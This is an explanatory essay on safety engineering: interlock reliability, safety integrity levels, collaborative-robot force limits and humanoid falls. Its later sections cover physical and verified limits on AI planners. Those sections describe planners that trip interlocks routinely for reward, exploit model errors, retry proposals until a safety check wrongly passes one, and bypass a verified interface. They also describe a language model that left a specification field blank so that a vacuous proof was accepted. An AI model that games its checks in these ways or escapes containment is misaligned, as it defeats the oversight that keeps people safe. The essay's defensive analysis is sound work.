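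Some interlock failures are harmless, such as a broken wire, which stops the mixer and reveals the fault. A dangerous failure, such as a welded contact, lets the mixer run normally, so nobody notices it until a test or an emergency.

Suppose dangerous, undetected failures occur at a rate λ of one per million hours, and a technician tests the interlock every *T* = 8,760 hours, or once a year. Just after a test, the probability that the interlock has failed is roughly zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to λ*T*, which is 0.00876, just before the next test. The average is half of that:

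λ*T*/2 ≈ 0.0044

The interlock would be broken in about one emergency in 230, a figure called the average probability of failure on demand. The calculation assumes that the test detects every dangerous failure and that repairs take no time.

A second interlock channel helps a great deal if either channel can stop the machine on its own. If the two failed independently, the probability that both had failed by time *t* after the test would be (λ*t*)², and its average over the year would be (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.000026. This is somewhat more than the square of 0.0044, because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the year.

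Real channels share causes of failure, such as heat, vibration or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. If a proportion β of dangerous failures affects both channels at once, the average becomes

[(1 − β)λ*T*]²/3 + βλ*T*/2

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.000023 and the second, for common causes, is 0.000219, or about nine-tenths of the total of roughly 0.00024. A third identical channel would remove most of the first term but leave the second, so the money might be better spent on a channel with a different kind of sensor in a different place. According to NRC guidance, concern about common-cause failures in reactor licensing dates back to at least 1969.

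### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The standard uses the average probability of failure on demand if the plant needs the protection no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it needs the protection more often or continuously.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
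|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

On these numbers, the single channel reaches SIL 2 and the duplicated one reaches SIL 3. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to contactor, so a relay labelled "SIL 3" does not by itself make the mixer's guard SIL 3. The standard also requires fault tolerance and measures to avoid design mistakes, which the failure figures don't cover.

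If the plant needs the single channel more than once a year, the channel's rating falls to SIL 1 without any change to the hardware, because its rate of one dangerous failure per million hours is just outside the SIL 2 range.

### When the controller leans on the interlock

Suppose the plant needs the single channel once in ten years. Multiplying 0.1 demands a year by 0.0044 gives one accident about every 2,300 years. The same multiplication doesn't work at one demand a day. It would give an accident every seven or eight months, but an accident requires a broken interlock, and this one breaks only once in 114 years on average.

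The multiplication fails because each breakdown can cause at most one accident before somebody discovers it. With δ demands a year at random times, the share of breakdowns that meet a demand before the next yearly test is

1 − (1 − e^−δ)/δ

This gives an accident about every 310 years at one demand a year and every 127 years at ten. As demands become constant, the interval approaches 114 years. Monthly tests would make the interlock about 12 times safer if demands were rare, but they barely help under constant demand, since the next demand nearly always comes before the next test. The 114-year figure may be too high, because frequent switching wears out contactors.

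Duplication still helps under constant demand, but the duplicated channel's interval shortens by a similar factor, from roughly 41,000 years at one demand in ten years to about 2,000 years under constant demand.

Engineers usually assume that demands are rare, because a demand means something has gone wrong. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, defines a safety system as one that "acts in response to a fault". In the US, General Design Criterion 13 reflects a similar assumption. As the NRC guidance summarises it, the criterion calls for controls that keep the plant within its normal range and instruments that help "to minimize challenges to safety systems".

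A planner can place demands on an interlock even when nothing is faulty. Suppose an interlock shuts down a chemical vessel at 200°C, and the vessel produces more the hotter it runs. Its highest temperature each hour varies around the planner's target with a standard deviation of 1°C, independently from hour to hour. A target of 196°C would cause a trip about once in three and a half years, 197°C about 12 trips a year, and 198°C about 200. If the planner's reward counts only the extra output, it favours the higher targets, and raising the target from 196°C to 198°C is enough to make an emergency device operate routinely.

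A human operator who loses a day's production to an interlock trip and has to explain why will probably choose a lower target next time. A planner will do so only if its reward or safety specification penalizes trips. For a hoist with a limit switch at the top of its travel, the fastest plan may be to run at full speed until the switch cuts the power. This plan never exceeds the limit, but it trips the switch on every lift.

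Designers can set the planner's limit below the trip point and treat every trip as a failure of the planner, even when the trip works. Some reactors have a separate layer, called a limitation system, that acts when a reading drifts out of its normal range, ideally early enough to avoid a trip. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) lists limitation systems alongside reactor protection among the uses of a digital platform made by Framatome.

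### HARDENS: proving the trip logic

The formula λ*T*/2 covers parts that break at random, but not programming mistakes. A programming mistake is present from the first day in every channel that runs the same program, and it causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it arrive. According to ONR guidance, computer-based safety systems are inherently complex and "not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment".

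The trip decision may be simple enough to verify instead. In 2021 the NRC hired Galois, a US company that specialises in mathematical proofs about software, to build a demonstration reactor trip system. The project, High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS), took nine months, according to Galois' *How Do You Modernize Safety Critical Designs in Nuclear Power*.

The introduction to the code repository for Galois' *HARDENS*, written partly while the work was under way, describes the method. The engineers wrote the requirements in a formal language and used automated solvers to check that they were complete, consistent and could all be met at once. They then built an executable mathematical model of the whole system, including its sensors and actuators, and checked it against the requirements. Their tools used this model to generate program code and circuit designs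 for a few critical components. The engineers also wrote versions by hand, and verified that the handwritten and generated versions matched the model and each other. A separate proof showed that the processor design followed the published definition of its instruction set.

Other parts were only tested. The engineers generated tests for the complete system from the model and ran them on simulated versions. When they wrote the introduction, they had not yet tested the full hardware. They had verified a single processor and run it on a circuit board, but had only sketched the three-processor chip that would run the trip system. Galois' later project page for *HARDENS* lists a three-core chip among the formally assured hardware. The project left out security engineering, so its proofs do not cover an attacker who changes the program or its inputs.

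Bloomfield (2024), in *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, tried to organise the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a regulator could review. He called HARDENS an impressive demonstration but found it "Not all complete". Some of the usual evidence existed only as instructions for generating it. He questioned the specification of handwritten code for the display and self-tests, how the design met the independence requirements, and whether some steps from one model to the next were formal proofs or only careful rewriting. He acknowledged that some of these doubts might come from misunderstanding or from the limited scope of his study, which did not judge whether the system would be acceptable in a real reactor. NRC staff were less concerned about the gaps. Birla, Carte and colleagues (2024), in *Correct-by-Construction Reactor Protection Systems*, say they were mostly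 in secondary or supporting evidence.

To guard against common-cause failure from a shared programming mistake, nuclear operators often need a second system of a different design, which costs money and lengthens the review. According to Galois, an international series of workshops in 2023 used HARDENS to explore whether proofs could make the second design unnecessary. Proofs could plausibly reduce the part of β that comes from programming mistakes, but they would not prevent failures caused by heat or vibration that reaches every channel, or by a requirement that was wrong to begin with. Similarly, Birla and Carte note that a hazard analysis that finds no uncontrolled hazards does not show that none exist.

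Commercial systems have adopted some of the same methods. Berard and Kreckel describe how Framatome uses CompCert, a compiler mathematically proven to produce machine code that behaves as the source program specifies. Inspecting that machine code revealed a recurring pattern that ran more slowly than necessary. They explain how formal methods can fix this inside the compiler while reducing the amount of software engineers have to trust.

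## How do limits on force, speed and travel bound what an actuator can do?

A limit built into an actuator applies to every command, so unlike an interlock, it does not have to detect danger. Small motors, slipping clutches, flow restrictors and mechanical stops work this way without a computer. Robots that share a workspace with people have similar limits, but usually rely on sensors and software to enforce them.

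### Limits that need no computer

An electric motor's torque, or turning force, is proportional to the current in its windings. In a simple motor with supply voltage *V*, winding resistance *R* and motor constant *K*, the greatest steady torque is *KV*/*R*, which the motor produces when something holds it still. As the motor speeds up, it generates a voltage that opposes the supply, so its speed levels off at about *V*/*K*. A controller that can choose any voltage up to *V* cannot drive the motor past either value, although a falling load could.

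A gearbox trades speed for force. With a ratio of 100 to 1, the output shaft turns 100 times more slowly and, ignoring friction, pushes 100 times harder, so a motor that a child could stop by hand may crush a finger when geared. The gearbox also makes the motor harder to push back, because the rotor's inertia is multiplied at the output by the square of the ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² then has an effective inertia of 1 kg m², the same as a 4 kg mass at the end of a half-metre arm.

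A slip clutch can cap the torque after the gearbox. A spring presses two friction plates together, and the plates slide past each other when the torque exceeds what friction can hold. The cap changes as heat, wear and oil alter the friction.

In a hydraulic machine, a flow restrictor is a narrow opening in the pipe that feeds a cylinder. The flow through it is roughly proportional to the square root of the pressure difference across it, so doubling that difference makes the piston only about 41 per cent faster. But the restrictor does not cap force, because when the piston meets an obstacle and stops, the flow stops too, and the full pump pressure builds up behind the piston. Capping the force requires a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure.

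A mechanical stop, such as a steel block at the end of a rail, limits how far an actuator can travel, but it must also absorb the energy of whatever hits it. A 200 kg carriage moving at 1 metre per second carries 100 joules, and a buffer that stops it within a centimetre exerts an average force of 10,000 newtons. At 2 metres per second, the force rises to 40,000 newtons. The block may therefore hold only if something else limits the carriage's speed.

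### How a collaborative robot limits its force

Traditional industrial robots work behind fences. Collaborative robots, or cobots, are usually lighter, with rounded edges, and some work without a fence under a method called power and force limiting. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says in its guidance that designers must keep the force and pressure of any contact below set limits, whether the robot's arm, its tool or the part it is carrying touches the person.

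Low weight and soft covers make collisions less harmful, but most cobots also detect contact electronically. In one common method, the robot compares the torque at each joint with the torque a model of the arm predicts for the current movement. If the difference is too large, the controller treats it as a collision and stops or backs away. The limit is therefore only partly physical, because it also depends on working sensors, a correct model of the arm and its load, and software that reacts quickly.

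ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), states that when a robot controls speed and force around people, "the integrity of the safety-related control system is of major importance". The current robot standard, ISO (2025), has separate clauses for mechanical, electromechanical and software-based ways of limiting a robot's motion.

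A robot arm can exceed its software force limit in a collision. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which two cobots struck a force gauge. One of them, a UR10e, was set to a maximum tool force of 120 newtons, a maximum tool speed of 0.75 metres per second and a stopping time of 300 milliseconds. Some of its impacts exceeded 500 newtons, the most the gauge could measure, although the robot was moving at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The controller can reduce the motors' push once it detects contact, but by then the moving arm is already pressing into whatever it has hit.

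These limits are still much stronger than a line in an ordinary control program. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), typical high-risk safety functions in industrial robots must reach safety integrity level (SIL) 2 with enough redundancy to survive one hardware fault, or the equivalent grade, performance level d. An AI planner that could send only motion commands could not switch these functions off, though a technician might later change their settings. But these functions have a much larger trusted base than a mechanical limiter made of a spring and two friction plates.

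### Trapped hands and free hands

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp part of a person's body against something else, such as a table. In transient contact, the person's body is free to recoil. The specification treats transient contact as lasting less than half a second.

Each region of the body has its own limits. The force limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, and the limit for the face is 65 newtons. The limits for transient contact are twice as high, except on the face, skull and forehead, where they stay the same.

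These figures come largely from a University of Mainz study completed in 2014. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) recount in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, researchers there used a standard procedure to measure the pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. They applied the pressure slowly, so the study did not measure impacts. ISO doubled the limits for impacts and justified this with earlier biomechanical experiments.

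Pain begins well before most injuries, so a limit based on pain leaves some margin. It also avoids a shortage of data on injury thresholds, which researchers know mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. These sources provide little information about bruises. However, the sample of a hundred healthy adults, though perhaps a reasonable guide to a factory workforce, is a poor guide to children or frail older people. The robot standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public.

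ISO expected the limits to change as evidence accumulated. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, has since tested more than 100 people, using a swinging pendulum for impacts and a pressure device for pinching. It used the results to calculate separate limits for trapped and free contact at all 29 places on the body. These tests are better evidence than doubling the results of slow pressing.

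In February 2025, ISO moved most of the 2016 specification into the second part of its main robot standard, ISO 10218. According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits went into an annex unchanged. The new edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because ISO now holds that only an application can be collaborative. The same arm might be safe stacking cardboard boxes but dangerous handling glass. The 2016 specification may still become a standard of its own, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports it eventually will.

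### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

Designers need to convert a force limit into something they can set before a collision. ISO's method models the robot and the body part as two masses, with a spring between them to represent the skin and flesh.

Suppose a robot with effective mass *m*_R moves at speed *v* into a stationary body part with effective mass *m*_H. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is *m*_R*v*/(*m*_R + *m*_H). The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before, and the difference is

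½μ*v*², where μ = *m*_R*m*_H/(*m*_R + *m*_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. At this moment the missing energy is in the spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*, so

½μ*v*² = *F*²/2*k*

*v* = *F*/√(μ*k*)

If *F* is the force limit, *v* is the highest safe speed. ISO's derivation assumes that the two bodies do not bounce apart, but Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce.

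ISO's body model gives each part of the body an effective mass and a stiffness, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023) reproduce in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, while a chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. ISO calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 24 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 12 kg.

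| Contact with a 12 kg robot | Force limit | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 N | 3.2 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 12 kg | 0.15 m/s |

The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy at the same force. But the robot must approach the chest more slowly, because the torso moves much less than a hand does when something hits it.

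A trapped hand can't move, so the last row treats its mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's own. ISO's specification instead lowers the force limit for trapping and leaves the hand's mass unchanged. That would allow 0.68 metres per second, more than four times the speed in the table, and at that speed the formula predicts a force of about 640 newtons on a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues find that the specification may underestimate the risk of trapping, most of all for the neck, hands and arms. The physics seems to support this, and Svarny and colleagues also treat a trapped hand as immovable.

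### Why a weak motor can still hit hard

The formula also shows why a cap on motor force is not enough to limit the force of an impact. A motor limited to 50 newtons gives an arm 25 joules if it pushes the arm for half a metre. If the arm then pins a hand against a table, the force on the hand peaks at about 1,900 newtons. The arm's mass makes no difference, because a heavier arm with the same energy moves more slowly. To stay within the 140-newton limit, the arm would have to start less than 3 millimetres from the hand.

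A cap on energy deals with this directly, and the 2025 standard comes close to one in Class I, its new category for very weak robots. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, lists the limits as 10 kg, 50 newtons and 250 millimetres per second. A machine within all three carries less than a third of a joule of kinetic energy. Robots are classified by what the manipulator could do without its safety functions, so a strong arm set to a low speed doesn't qualify. Class I robots face lighter requirements for their control systems, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm. The standard therefore lets a physically weak machine rely less on its software. Most industrial robots are too heavy, strong or fast to qualify.

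Software can limit the energy of stronger robots. Zanella and colleagues describe "virtual energy tanks", in which a program tracks the energy the controller puts into the robot and blocks any more once the tank is empty. This works even with controllers that nobody fully understands, and researchers have used it to keep a robot trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, below a chosen energy. If the tank is too large, it may never run out and so never restrain the robot. Even a modest amount of energy can be dangerous if the robot releases it all at once, so some designs limit power as well.

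### What happens in real collisions

The formula treats the robot as a single lump with a fixed mass, but an outstretched arm can be much easier to push back than a folded one, depending on the direction of the push. Across 934 measured impacts, Svarny and colleagues found that the force could more than double from one part of a robot's workspace to another. The force was generally lower farther from the base and higher above the table. The formula overestimated it in some places and underestimated it in others, in some cases so badly that a collision at a speed the formula allowed would have exceeded ISO's limit.

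The UR10e bounced back from the gauge, so the contact was brief even though a hand in the same position would have been trapped against a table, while the KUKA LBR iiwa stayed in contact and oscillated. For a trapped hand, the formula allowed the UR10e only 0.13 metres per second. The measurements supported 0.36 metres per second at one position, if the bounce justified using the higher limit for brief contact. But the controller produced the bounce, so a designer who relied on it would be adding the manufacturer's proprietary software to the trusted base.

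Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which would permit higher speeds under the formula. They report that it works on two simulated robots. But the arm's actual mass would not change, so if the controller failed, the arm would be moving too fast for that mass.

Physical padding can also allow a robot to move faster. If a cover is as soft as the hand it hits, the combined stiffness halves and the permitted speed rises by about 41 per cent, provided the cover does not squash flat. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that the formula's predictions for covered robots were more accurate overall when it included the padding's softness.

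Earlier research had studied serious injury rather than pain. Some of its first results were alarmingly high because two groups used the wrong units for acceleration in the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car safety. The criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so using metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity inflates the result about 300 times. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger describe the error in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009). Haddadin's group had been the first to correct it.

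In their own experiments at a car crash-test laboratory, they drove a lightweight arm into a dummy and then compared industrial robots of different weights. They concluded that collisions with a freely moving person were only part of the danger, and that even a light robot could seriously injure somebody it had trapped. The formula gives one reason why. At the same speed, an enormously heavy robot would hit a free head only about 17 per cent harder than a 12 kg robot, because the head moves away. If the head were trapped, a robot 100 times heavier would hit it 10 times harder.

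### Sharp tools

Force limits assume a fairly blunt contact. A thumb can push on a table with 50 newtons and do no harm, but the same force on the point of a needle would drive it through skin. ISO therefore limits pressure as well as force. DGUV (2019) draws the combined limit as a line that rises in proportion to the contact area and then levels off:

*F*_max = the smaller of *pA* and *F*_limit

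Here *p* is the pressure limit and *A* is the contact area. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure limit for a brief contact with the hand is 200 newtons per square centimetre. Any contact area above 1.4 square centimetres then allows the full 280 newtons. A screwdriver tip of 0.1 square centimetres allows only 20 newtons, which lowers the 12 kg robot's speed limit from 1.35 metres per second to about 0.10. A point of one square millimetre allows 2 newtons and a speed of 0.01 metres per second. Even that limit may be too high, because a point sinks into flesh more easily than the blunt probe used to measure stiffness.

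No practical robot would work at a centimetre per second, so a sharp tool needs a guard or some other way of keeping people out of reach. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who helped to write the standards, said that a force-limited robot with a knife "should be properly guarded."

The safe speed therefore depends on what the robot is holding. A planner that can choose its own tools can change the safe speed by a factor of 100 without altering a safety setting. A designer could fix one blunt gripper to the arm and keep sharp objects out of its reach, or set the speed limit for the sharpest object it might pick up.

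### The cost in speed

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much speed a cautious designer gives up with a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. Their baseline was the average speed limit when the body part the robot might hit is known, the limit uses the robot's true effective mass in each position, and the robot cannot trap anybody. They then removed these advantages and calculated how much of the baseline speed remained.

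| What the designer assumes | Face | Chest | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's fixed estimate of the robot's mass | 70% | 57% | 90% |
| The same, and the person may be trapped | 47% | 27% | 14% |
| The same, and any contact may be with the face | 46% | 6% | 5% |

In the last row, the robot is limited to about 0.10 metres per second everywhere, so it would need about ten seconds to carry a part one metre. Zanella and colleagues say many small firms accept this kind of worst-case setting because it is cheap and simple. They recommend using cameras and other sensors to track people so that the robot can speed up when it is safe.

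That would recover much of the lost speed, but the limit would then depend on a vision system recognising a face every time. A fixed limit of 0.10 metres per second needs no vision system, and a designer could enforce it with gearing alone. This is awkward for anyone who wants hardware limits around an AI planner, because the limits with the smallest trusted base also slow the actuator the most.

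### Robots that fall over

All these robots stand on a fixed base or stable wheels, so they can usually stop by applying their brakes and cutting their power. A two-legged humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its balance. Prather and Keller explain in their report for an IEEE study group that it is not necessarily safe with every joint braked and its power off, because it may topple.

The average humanoid in a database of more than 160 models is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 75 centimetres, the fall releases about 490 joules. That is roughly 300 times the energy that a person's chest absorbs at ISO's limit for brief contact, although a person underneath would absorb only part of it. Limits on arm speed or grip force don't reduce this energy, but halving the robot's height and weight would cut it to about a quarter.

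An emergency stop is also harder to design for a walking humanoid, which may need to take another step or swing its arms to avoid a fall. Either movement could hit somebody. Those movements become part of the safety system, which is difficult to rate in failures per hour because whether a robot recovers from a stumble depends on its posture, the floor and what pushed it. It may fall even when every component is working. When Prather and Keller published their report, no standard test measured how well a humanoid keeps its balance.

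ISO is drafting a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots. In its proposal, ISO noted that none of its existing safety standards covered them, although some of these robots were already in use. Drafting began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. The first part, ISO 25785-1, is at the committee draft stage, so its requirements may still change.

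On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the California company Figure AI, sued it for wrongful dismissal. Gruendel says he warned executives that the company's humanoid robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). His lawyers say the company fired him days after his most direct and best-documented complaints (Newsio, 2025, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*). Figure has said that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

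The complaint alleges that the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull in impact tests, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). These are one side's claims in a legal dispute. Even if the force figure is right, its significance depends on how fast the robot was moving and what it struck, since the same arm can produce very different forces.

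The new draft ISO standard would not determine how strong a household humanoid may be, because it covers only industrial sites that exclude the public or restrict public access, and explicitly excludes home robots. It refers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. Prather and Keller say that ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise the risk of falling but does not address robots that balance themselves.

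## What does a physical limit add to a proof that a plan is safe?

A verified planner's proof covers one plan in one world model. A physical limit supports the claim that no sequence of commands can push the plant past a given threshold. This claim holds even if the planner is malicious, and the model needed to justify it can be very small. But it covers only harm that requires crossing that threshold.

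### A tank that the pump cannot overfill

Suppose a water company stores drinking water in a tank with vertical sides, a base of 20 square metres and a rim 10 metres up. An AI planner runs the pump that fills it. The pump can deliver at most 0.02 cubic metres a second, so the level rises by at most

0.02 / 20 = 0.001 metres a second

or 1 millimetre a second. A float switch at 9 metres cuts the pump's power within 10 seconds, and in that time the level can rise by another centimetre. If the installer may have set the switch up to a centimetre too high, the water still stays below 9.02 metres.

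This argument doesn't depend on the planner's aims or skill. Whatever the planner commands, the pump runs at between zero and 0.02 cubic metres a second, and water leaving the tank can only lower the level.

The planner's own proof might be that tonight's pumping schedule keeps the level between 4 and 8 metres. To check that, the verifier needs a forecast of how much water the town will use. A burst main or a heatwave could make the forecast wrong, and the proof would then no longer apply to the real tank. The two claims can be written side by side:

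In model *M*, plan *p* keeps the level between 4 and 8 metres.

In model *m*, every sequence of commands keeps the level below 9.02 metres.

*M* has to describe the town, while *m* contains only the tank's base area, the pump's maximum flow rate, the switch's height and response time, and the assumption that water enters only through the pump. An inspector could check the first four with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

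The last one is harder to check. Suppose an old pipe also feeds the tank from a spring, and after heavy rain it delivers 0.03 cubic metres a second. The float switch cuts the pump at 9 metres as designed, but the level keeps rising at 1.5 millimetres a second and reaches the rim about 11 minutes later. An overflow pipe would work better because it drains water from any source, up to its own capacity.

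Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that hold in every possible world at the top of their scale of world models, because these specifications need no model. The float switch ranks lower because its guarantee holds for every command but not in every possible world.

The switch also limits only the water's height. The planner could let the water stand until its chlorine had decayed, or leave the tank so low that the taps ran dry, without the water reaching the switch. The company must rely on the planner's proof alone to rule out these harms.

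### Ten thousand small chances of error

A small chance of error at each step can leave that proof with little force. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)^*n*, an error chance ε of 0.0001 at each of *n* = 10,000 steps reduces the guaranteed chance of safety to

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A planner that makes one decision a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over a year of such decisions, ε would have to be about one in 3 billion.

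The other 63 per cent is the greatest chance that the model is wrong at some point, not the chance of an accident, because many errors would do no harm. The bound also assumes that the chance of error at each step stays at or below ε however the earlier steps went. If ε is only a limit for each step considered on its own, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − *n*ε, which is zero here.

Suppose every error in the model would lead the planner to overfill the tank. Without the float switch, the chance of an overflow in those three hours could be as high as 63 per cent. A switch as reliable as the single-channel interlock described earlier, which is broken about one time in 230, reduces that chance to about 0.4 per cent, even if the model is certain to be wrong. This lower figure depends on wires, contacts and yearly tests rather than on ε. The switch does not prevent stale water, so the chance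 of that could still be as high as 63 per cent.

The switch can also make the planner's proof easier to trust by helping to keep the plant within the conditions where the model is accurate. If the pump is the only inflow, the verifier can assume the level stays below 9.02 metres, so the model doesn't have to cover a flooded pump room.

### A planner that finds the errors

If engineers estimate ε from ordinary operation, the true value may be much higher for a planner that searches hard. Suppose one candidate plan in 10,000 contains a modelling error that makes it look better than any sound plan. A planner that picks candidates at random will choose a flawed one about once in 10,000 steps. A planner that compares 1,000 independent candidates at each step and takes the best will choose a flawed one about 9.5 per cent of the time. After ten steps, it has about a 37 per cent chance of having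 avoided every flawed plan, the same as the random planner has after 10,000 steps.

A safety check on each proposal can fail in the same way, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, every proposal is unsafe and the check has a 5 per cent chance of approving each one. If the planner submits proposals until one passes and carries that one out, the chance of an unsafe action is 40 per cent within 10 tries and 92 per cent within 50. The planner does not need to intend harm, because retrying after a rejection is a normal way to run such systems.

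Those figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent. If a single fault makes the check wrong about either all the proposals or none of them, further tries don't raise the chance of a failure. If the mistakes never coincide, 20 tries are enough to guarantee a failure.

Their remedy is for the gate to work out the full set of permitted actions from the state of the plant, without considering what the planner has proposed. What then matters at each step is the chance that this set contains any unsafe action at all. Call the limit on that chance α_*t* at step *t*, and let η be the chance that the design analysis behind the gate and its fallback is wrong. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of breaking the safety specification is at most

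α_1 + α_2 + … + α_*T* + η

for any planner whatever. The planner may know the true state of the plant and every mistake the gate has just made, and somebody may even replace it halfway through. The proof does require that the planner has no other route to the actuators.

The float switch allows any pump rate while the liquid level is below 9 metres and no pumping above that. It doesn't evaluate plans, so a planner that considers a thousand of them doesn't get a thousand chances to find one that the switch wrongly allows.

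A gate of this kind is limited by its sensors. Suppose the company wants one that stops contaminated water from entering the tank, but its sensor gives nearly the same readings for clean water as for water containing a dissolved pesticide. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of allowing something unsafe, β is the chance of refusing something useful and safe, and δ measures how far the two sets of readings differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If δ is 0.1 and the company requires α to be at most 0.01, the gate must turn away clean water at least 89 per cent of the time. No algorithm can improve on this with the same readings, so the company would need a better sensor. By contrast, a float can easily tell high water from low water.

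### A boundary proved in software

Containment verification uses a proof about software to support the same kind of claim as the tank's, one that covers every action the AI could choose. Moon and Varshney applied this method to the PocketFlow framework.

The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program represents the AI as a procedure with no code, specified only by the type of action it returns. The proof must therefore hold for any actions of that type, in any order, just as the tank argument must hold for any pump rate.

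The rest of the proof compares two state machines, which are descriptions of how a system moves from one state to the next. An abstract machine captures the safety policy in a simple form, and a concrete machine describes how the framework operates. The proof, called a refinement, has to establish that

- the two machines start in matching states;
- whenever the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a matching step in response to the same action, after which their states still match;
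- if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the concrete one.

A separate proof shows that the abstract machine always obeys the policy. By induction, the concrete machine then obeys it too, however long it runs. Dafny checks the proofs and translates the verified program into Python.

PocketFlow's policy lets the AI read files only inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a maximum number of steps. If the AI requests a file outside that folder, the framework rejects the request. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

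The result is strong partly because the narrow interface allows only four kinds of action. If one of them had been "run any command on this computer", the proof could still have been valid, but it would have ruled out very little.

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, and one of their tests exposed a weakness in this approach. They gave the model a standard template that did not fit the program and let it read the program's code. The model left one of the template's fields blank, so the safety condition on that field was trivially true because the field never held anything to check. The specification passed all three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. Somebody still has to read the specification to check whether it rules anything out.

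The theorem also applies only within the framework. If an approved tool opens a valve, the proof covers the request to open it but not where the water goes. The float switch responds to the water level, so it limits the outcome even when every request complied with the policy.

### What wiring can do for effect exclusivity

The theorem assumes effect exclusivity, which means that the AI has no way around the verified interface. Moon and Varshney warn that, apart from bugs in the layers beneath the framework, the AI's code might bypass the interface by calling other programs directly or finding an open network connection. They recommend adding a sandbox, which is software that confines a program from a lower layer, but engineers have generally tested and audited sandboxes rather than proved them correct.

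Hardware could remove many of these routes. The company could run the planner on a separate computer with no radio and a single data cable, connected to a second computer that runs the verified framework. A flaw in the operating system might let the planner control everything on its own machine, but its messages would still reach the second computer as data to check. An inspector would trace one cable instead of auditing millions of lines of code on the planner's machine. The second computer would still need correct code to turn incoming messages into actions, and its network connections would need the same scrutiny.

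Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, proposes building the trusted part of a control system into a configurable chip, which would make it immune to faults in the operating system.

Wiring can't block effects that don't travel through wires. An engineer may read the planner's advice on a screen and act on it, and two computers in the same room can affect each other through a shared power supply or the air around them. The missing route may not involve a computer, as in the example of the spring on the hill.

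### A simple controller in reserve

Cutting the power is a good response to an overfull tank but not to an aircraft flying too low. In the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture, a design for systems that can't safely be shut off. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the plant most of the time, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. According to Foo's summary, Sha argued that a simple, reliable core matters more than having several different designs.

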